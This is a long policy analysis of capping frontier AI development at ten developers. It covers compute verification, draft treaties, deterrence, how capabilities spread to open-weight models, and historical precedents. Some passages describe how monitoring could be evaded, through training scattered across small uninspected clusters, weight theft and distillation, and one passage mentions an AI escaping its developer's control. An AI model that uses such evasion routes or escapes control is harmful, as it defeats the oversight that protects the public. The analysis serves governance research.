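Chips could keep a secure log of their activity. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips or measure their power use. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted computer and compare the results. Staff could report violations or answer inspectors' questions, and intelligence agencies could look for anything the other methods missed. Baker and colleagues think that each of these methods, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

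Only the methods that rely on people are ready to use, and how well they work depends on the staff's loyalty and skill at lying. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices that the other methods need, and a determined state could probably get round the existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take another two to five years to develop.

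Inspectors need a precise estimate of how efficiently a developer's chips ran, because a small error could hide a large training run. Suppose a permitted developer has 20,000 H100s. At the speed in the formula above, they could do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the developer declares only 1.4 × 10²⁶, inspectors should ask what happened to the rest. But the developer could reply that its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed rather than 50, which would account for the whole difference. The gap of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently chips can run a given task among the problems researchers still have to solve.

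Outside the ten places, inspectors could use a cruder method. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model) does. If an operator had to connect its chips with slow cables, it could serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method as promising and probably possible with existing technology, but notes many drawbacks, including that it depends on how developers train models today.

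### What would change with ten places

Under a halt, any large training run is a violation, so inspectors only need to establish that one is happening. Under a number cap, the same run would be legal for ten developers and illegal for everyone else, so inspectors would have to find out who controlled it and who would receive the weights. For example, a permitted developer might secretly train a model for an excluded company, and the power use and network traffic could look the same as for its own work. If the cap applied to models, inspectors would also have to distinguish a permitted model from an extra one in the same building.

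Slow cables wouldn't help at the permitted sites, because frontier training needs fast ones. MIRI's last resort would also be difficult to use there. If inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the draft requires the operator to turn them off, which would shut down a project that the cap allowed.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, whereas the cap would let ten competing developers continue it. Some of their discoveries would reach people outside the cap, so an eleventh developer would need fewer chips as the ten got better at training.

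*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, contains the closest thing to a permitted place under a cap. A 15-member council could authorise training above 10²⁴ FLOP by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. The head of the treaty's agency would have to consider the activity safe, and the agency would oversee it. Governments could turn this into a number cap by granting ten permanent exemptions for frontier models, but they would lose the case-by-case judgement that makes the exemptions fairly safe.

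### Responding to violations

The same draft lets any member ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If a majority of the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The council could respond to a violation by ordering closer monitoring, making the country give up chips, or calling for sanctions.

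If these measures failed or there was no time for them, members could take "protective actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the treaty. They could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

Such force would be harder to justify under a cap than under the prohibition MIRI's researchers propose. They argue that superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so their prohibition applies to all countries equally. Under a cap of ten, a government that bombed an eleventh developer would be attacking it for doing what ten others were doing legally, perhaps some of them in the attacker's own country.

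*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang, describes a form of deterrence that relies on a similar threat but needs no treaty. They argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for overwhelming AI superiority as a danger to its own survival and would disrupt it. That power could begin by spying, then sabotage training runs with covert cyberattacks, and finally attack the data centres. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither gains much by racing for dominance.

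*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the great powers. The paper recommends that states make the standoff more stable by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

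Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, it must act before the rival has harmed anyone, based on a guess about how close the rival's project is to success. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not an important discovery by the people inside it. Sabotage might cause only a short delay if the developer had copies of the model elsewhere. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the threat might not be believable. A frightened government might also strike too early.

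Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge, because a large AI project gives spies and hackers many ways in, and a government that might be caught has to allow for that risk. They also thought the alternatives were worse. Barnett makes a related point about credibility, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also act against someone else's.

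These replies apply mainly to rival great powers. MAIM offers little help against a small developer outside the cap, which may have no large site to threaten. It also wouldn't keep the number of developers at ten, since a government would have no reason to sabotage a project that posed no threat to it.

### How governments could lose the ability to act

Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. He describes about 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

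| Ease of reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need much less training compute; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of a model that can spread without human help |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; chip factories in too many countries; training across many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
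| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 12,000 chips today would need about 1,300 in two years, and governments might not find a cluster that small. At the fastest rate, it would need 200 after one year.

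Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Training normally leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This is a serious problem for any plan that would require developers to delete their models when they lose their place under the cap. Because copies could survive, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, even on clusters of only a few chips.

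Barnett gives no dates or probabilities, and he says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, keeping chip-making equipment in a few countries, paying for research on monitoring, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Governments could do all of this without deciding how many developers there should be.

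A number cap would preserve less of this ability than a halt, because the ten permitted developers would keep making the kinds of progress that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse.

### Political capacity

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against companies it knows. According to Axios, it intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials acted because they feared cyberattacks, even though the administration publicly opposed heavy regulation. Axios calls the interventions improvised.

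A government that can hold back models from two of the country's most valuable companies can probably also exclude an eleventh American developer. But both interventions restricted access to existing models. To enforce a cap, officials would have to stop a company before or during training, when there might be no public sign of what it was doing. They would also need a standing rule that courts would uphold against a company that refused to cooperate.

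Power over domestic developers would not be enough, either. A cap that bound only American companies would not limit their Chinese rivals, and if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, Chinese companies would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt elsewhere.

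After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

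Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

MIRI's researchers sketch how an agreement might develop from such beginnings. America and China would first make joint declarations about unacceptable uses. They would then open secure channels, report to each other annually on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs, much like Schmidt's no-surprise rule. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The Shenzhen talks fit the beginning of this sequence. The aims Bessent listed did not include disclosing data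 centres, giving notice of training runs or limiting the number of developers.

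## Would the capabilities spread anyway?

Even a perfectly enforced cap of ten would apply only to models at the frontier, which keeps advancing. A model among the ten best in the world today will be unremarkable in a few years, and nobody will need one of the ten permitted places to build a similar model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models happen to be, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The frontier costs more to reach every year, but once one developer has reached a fixed capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple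 of years later. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on consumer chips take even less time to match the frontier, a year or less.

A cap on the number of models targets the frontier, but terrorists and criminals need only a fixed level of capability, which gets easier to reach over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

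### How far behind open-weight models are

The time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long only its first developers have a capability. Epoch AI put this lag at four months on average for January to May 2026. It combined many tests into one score, found the best open-weight model available on each day, and measured back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that one.

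That method favours the open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare them for, and because companies don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

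The British government's AI Security Institute tested the cyberattack skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

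The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, so its lag on this test exceeded the institute's headline range of four to seven months. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and the simulation has no defenders. The institute also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

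| Test | Models or period | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI's internal cyber tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
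| UK AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap in cyber skills is widening or narrowing. They also cover only the models that developers have published. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models that they keep private.

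### How capabilities spread

Capabilities spread most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards by further training and run the model where nobody can monitor it. A cap would slow this only if it stopped the permitted developers from publishing weights and also covered the open-weight developers outside the ten.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or even above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, would not have applied to it. Yet it scored about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which was released six months earlier and which Epoch estimates took 86 times as much compute to train.

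Better algorithms explain part of that difference, but the rate of progress is uncertain: Barnett's range is 3 to 60 times less compute each year. The comparison with Grok 4 probably exaggerates the difference. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 was not especially strong for its size. A number cap would do little to slow this research, because ten competing developers would all want cheaper training. They might keep more of their methods secret, but researchers change jobs, and outsiders would continue to make their own discoveries.

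Kimi K2.5 may also have benefited from distillation. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts to conduct millions of exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on its answers. These are a competitor's allegations, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models improved. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body, also treats the rise of distillation as a reason to worry more about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

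A cap could slow distillation if the permitted developers checked their customers carefully or stopped selling access. With only ten sellers, a regulator could supervise those checks. But the sellers would still be competing for customers, and distillation could continue if even one of them was careless.

Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, did poorly on the hardest hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. This is plausible because the American companies sell versions with safeguards that refuse many hacking requests, so a copier has few good answers to learn from.

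Theft, unlike distillation, gives the thief the original model. If a closed model's weights took up a terabyte, as those of the largest open models do, a thief could send them over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Limiting the outgoing connection to one megabit a second would make the transfer take three months, but such a limit is hard to impose at a site serving millions of customers.

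Nobody can reliably measure theft of model weights, because thieves have reason to stay quiet and victims may not notice. A cap would leave fewer targets and make each more valuable. A government that stole the weights might keep them to itself. If someone posted them online, the lag for that model would drop to zero.

Companies can also combine existing models. In June 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which passes parts of a task to other developers' models and assembles the results. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* claims that the system matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on demanding tests "without the risk of export controls". The launch was well timed for sales because the US government had just restricted Fable 5.

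These are the company's own test results. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) reports the objection that the system is only as independent as the models it uses, which in Sakana's tests included Anthropic's Claude Opus. Permitted developers could refuse to let such a system use their models, but someone could still build one from open-weight models, though it would probably be weaker.

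The last route is to spread a training run over many sites. The chips normally need fast cables to keep their copies of the weights in agreement, but some methods let each site train for longer between exchanges, so slower connections are enough. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 12,000 H100s, which could be split into 750 clusters of 16, the size that MIRI's treaty would leave uninspected. Under a looser rule that exempted clusters of 300 chips, 40 sites would be enough, although slow connections would leave the chips idle some of the time.

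Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic produced by training across scattered chips, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. A cap on the number of models would, if anything, encourage this kind of training, because it would give excluded companies a reason to scatter their chips, which ordinary companies have little reason to do today.

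### How a cap could change the lag

The measured lags come from a market where the leading companies sell their models to almost anyone. A cap could restrict those sales. If the ten models were shut away in guarded data centres, as Schmidt imagined, outsiders could no longer copy their answers or combine the models in systems like Fugu Ultra, and would probably take longer to catch up.

A freeze would instead close the gap. If the leaders stopped at an agreed level of capability and everyone else carried on, open-weight models would match them in roughly four to seven months on current figures, though they might take longer if they depend on copying new frontier models. A freeze on the leaders therefore protects against capabilities that don't exist yet, but existing ones will still spread.

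A number cap with a fixed compute threshold would fall between these cases. Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The ten permitted developers increase their compute fivefold a year, which is about the recent rate at the frontier. Everyone else must stay at the level of compute the frontier had reached when the cap began, but can use the same algorithms, which become g times more efficient each year. A capability that the permitted developers reach s years after the cap begins will then reach everyone else after a further delay of:

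lag = s × ln 5 / ln g

If g is 3, a capability from the end of the first year takes another 18 months to spread, and one from the end of the second year takes almost three years. If g is 60, the delays are about five and nine months. A longer cap therefore delays the spread more, and the delay is much longer if algorithms improve slowly.

These are best cases because they assume that nobody cheats, steals weights or distils the leaders' models, and that the excluded developers are already at the threshold. Moonshot could have used 17 times as much compute as it did for Kimi K2.5 before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cap would hardly have affected it for some time.

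### What a delay is worth

Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and the capability spreads six months after it appears at a permitted developer. If they start preparing as soon as it appears, they will be exposed for six months. If a cap lengthens the lag to ten months, they will be exposed for two. But if they start only when the first attacks arrive, they will be exposed for 12 months either way, and the cap will only delay when that exposure begins.

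Toner calls the gap between the frontier and widely available models an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, or to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these only as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

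She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to keep new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent, which she supports as long as nobody expects the restriction to be permanent. The second is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. A cap could make this testing easier, since fewer developers' models would need it. But it could also shorten the buffer if the ten developers, or the governments behind them, kept the results secret, because hospitals can't prepare for threats they don't know about.

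Some defences have to work much faster than others. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A buffer of several months would not prevent such attacks unless Firefox's developers used the time to get fixes to users sooner.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open release argued that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. But the same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A cap that kept such models away from attackers would also have kept them away from Hugging Face.

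### Strengthening defences instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A cap on the number of frontier models would be a clear example. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should instead put most of their effort into resilience, which means limiting the harm when something goes wrong and making harm less likely after a shock such as a leaked model.

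Critics of a cap argue that too many people already know how to build capable models, and that even today's training costs are small for a government or a rich company. As costs fall, enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Limiting the number of developers would also make many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the permitted developers' staff would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. If a model leaked, a society that had relied on the limit would have few other defences.

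Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where attacks happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. An email filter, a secure browser and a trained employee can each stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would control materials and equipment, which an attacker needs with or without AI.

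*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that nonproliferation can buy a few months at most, which roughly fits the measured lags. The essay cites software that has for years found security flaws automatically, on a scale no human could match. The software was free to attackers as well as defenders, but defenders gained more from it, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

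Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, none of which the US federal government has managed well.

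A government could cap the number of frontier models and also prepare for their capabilities to spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how those systems spread. They warn that such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows. A supporter of a cap could cite that warning as a reason to keep the number of developers low while defences improve.

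### When the last few months matter most

The lag may be longer than the average few months for the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that involve attacking the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is making the target run the attacker's code, which the best American models did in 20 tasks on average and Kimi K3 did in none.

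On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, though a real company might notice the failed attempts. The simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms.

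These results support the view that the last few months of progress can matter more than the months before. UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its lag estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat them. Keeping such models with a few developers would give defenders a useful amount of time if open models take two years to catch up, but little more than they have now if it takes six months. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that open models were still improving quickly in the autumn, though those attacks started from published fixes, which made them easier than the Chrome tasks.

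Some capabilities may also stay expensive to use. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of computing power to answer a question, it may have to run on large clusters that governments already monitor. So far, the cost of running open models has been too low to offer much protection. UK AISI estimates that an attempt on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus $85 with the closed models in the same comparison.

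The case for delay is strongest if AI improves very fast. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, because they expect the most dangerous period to be short. She has some sympathy for this view, and doubts that society could adapt in time if several new threats arrived within a few years.

She also limits her argument to misuse. People have successfully adapted before when new technology gave criminals better tools, but they have no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves. A system that escaped its developer's control could do harm before anyone copied it, so a long lag would not protect against this. A cap could reduce that risk only by changing how the ten permitted developers build and test their own models.

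## Have limits on the number of holders worked before?

Governments have tried before to limit how many parties hold dangerous technologies, and some limits have lasted for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five states as holders of nuclear weapons, and only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative strength of five navies. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given all dangerous nuclear work to a single international owner, but governments never adopted it.

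### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

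People often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, with limiting the number of countries that have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to stop more countries from getting them. According to a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive, the draft treaty grew out of great international concern about their further spread.

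The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), limits the number of states that may hold nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so by then, so only they qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promise not to help them do so. India first tested a device in 1974, seven years too late, and an amendment to admit it as a nuclear-weapon state would need the consent of all five. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea did, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

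The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how many weapons the five recognized nuclear-weapon states may have. The world's stock rose to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, when the treaty had been in force for 15 years, and is now about 12,000. A cap on the number of AI developers would likewise not limit the number of models.

It is hard to say how much the NPT achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his figures were a warning about what might happen without one. By 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, and probably Israel, rather than the ten he had warned of. The NPT had only just taken effect, so it can't explain much of that difference, though the negotiations may have discouraged some governments.

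Alliances, cost and pressure also limited the number of nuclear-armed states. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. Sweden dropped its programme in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon their weapons work.

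The treaty's effect is also hard to measure because countries with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how willing each country already was to accept such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, so the treaty probably helped. But an AI treaty could not count on the same results without similar alliances and pressure behind it.

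Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material for use in weapons. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept such checks. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member that had appeared to be complying, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. Inspectors of AI data centres would face the same problem with hidden clusters of chips.

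### The bargain with everyone else

Countries without nuclear weapons get two main promises in return for giving them up. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without weapons can no longer make its renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

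They complain that the five have treated a temporary privilege as permanent. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, an early draft stated that indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft omitted both this principle and criticism of countries that were expanding and modernising their arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, despite disagreeing about how to go about it.

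Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the five nuclear-weapon states were simply wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, though the immediate obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran.

Iran may test what happens when a country decides that the bargain no longer serves it. The United States and Israel have attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards, and Iran protested at the conference that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a state without such weapons. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Iran was still a member in October 2026, when withdrawal was on its parliament's agenda, according to Zee News'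 *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. In November 2026, Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if Iran's leaders asked for one.

A government that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps its scientists and much of the equipment it acquired as a member. The same exit clause would be a bigger problem in an AI treaty, because a departing government might already have a finished model and the chips to run it.

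### Would more nuclear powers be safer?

The NPT is based on the assumption that fewer nuclear powers are safer. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, disputed this in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that leaders go to war when they expect to win with bearable losses. Nuclear weapons make the possible losses enormous, and an attacker who can't be certain of destroying all of an enemy's warheads has good reason to hold back. A country with a small arsenal can therefore deter one with a large arsenal. Waltz thought that even reckless rulers want to survive, and favoured a slow spread of nuclear weapons that would give new nuclear powers and their neighbours time to adjust.

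Scott Sagan replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and often behave less sensibly than the leaders Waltz described. Officers follow routines that fail in unexpected conditions, hide their mistakes, and may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. New nuclear powers might also have weak civilian control over their armed forces, or weapons that an enemy could easily destroy.

Sagan drew many of his examples from the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear power would have. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

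Waltz and Sagan also disagreed about India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in Kashmir the next year. Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed limited. Sagan thought Pakistan's army had sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir because it believed its bomb would protect it from a major Indian response. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle the argument, because it fits Waltz's view but could also be luck.

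Waltz's argument depends on knowing whom to punish. It could apply to governments with large AI projects, but hardly to an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model. Sagan's argument applies to AI more easily, since deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic never intended the break-ins of 2026. But it also suggests that the permitted developers would still pose plenty of danger under a cap.

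### Smallpox virus

The control of smallpox virus more closely resembles Schmidt's picture of a few guarded sites in publicly known places. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After that, the virus was known to exist only in laboratories, which the World Health Organization (WHO) encouraged to destroy their stocks or send them to an authorised centre. By November 1978, 65 laboratories had complied and 11 still had the virus, according to Third World Network, a campaign group. From 1983 only two authorised sites remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

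Most laboratories lost little by complying because they had no disease left to treat and no product to sell. An accident in 1978 also showed the danger of keeping the virus. A medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, in England, caught the disease. RFE/RL (2011) reports that she died and that her mother fell ill but survived.

The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Russia's has been at Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk, since 1994. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to Vector in November 2025 and to the CDC in April and May 2026. According to WHO, independent experts carry out the inspections, usually after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory for annual maintenance. The inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach while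 people are handling live virus.

These inspections can improve safety at the two sites, but they can't show that nobody else has the virus. They also don't reveal everything an authorised holder's government is doing. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to America in 1992, later wrote that the Soviet Union, one of the two governments entrusted with the virus, had secretly stockpiled it for use as a weapon.

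Even a government acting in good faith can lose track of what it holds. In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the Maryland campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials labelled as smallpox virus that apparently dated from the 1950s. Two of them still contained live virus, tests showed. The vials had been forgotten rather than hidden from inspectors. A developer could lose track of a copy of a model's weights just as easily, and the copy would remain usable without cold storage.

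In 2017 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially produced DNA. Horsepox is not known to cause serious illness in people, and the team hoped to develop a better vaccine. But their work showed that limiting stocks of a virus doesn't stop people from making it again. To control smallpox, governments also have to consider the companies that sell DNA and the people who know how to use it. Researchers who rediscover how to train a dangerous model would weaken an AI cap in the same way, even if every existing copy stayed under guard.

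### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In Washington in 1922, they signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* with France and Italy. The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and listed the ones each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of most of their others, including some still under construction.

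The long-term ratio for total capital ship tonnage was 5 for America, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan and about 1.67 each for France and Italy. Schmidt's five American and three Chinese places happen to have the same ratio as the American and Japanese fleets. Japan accepted its lower limit partly to save money. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that America would have to shrink its own fleet. Without an agreement, America could have built far more ships than Japan. The Chinese government might accept fewer places than America for a similar reason, if it expected to fall further behind without a deal.

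The treaty created no inspectors, but a government would have struggled to hide a battleship, which took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval officers could often observe. Governments could still cheat on details such as a ship's true weight. But the main limits held for more than ten years, and the powers built very few new capital ships in that time.

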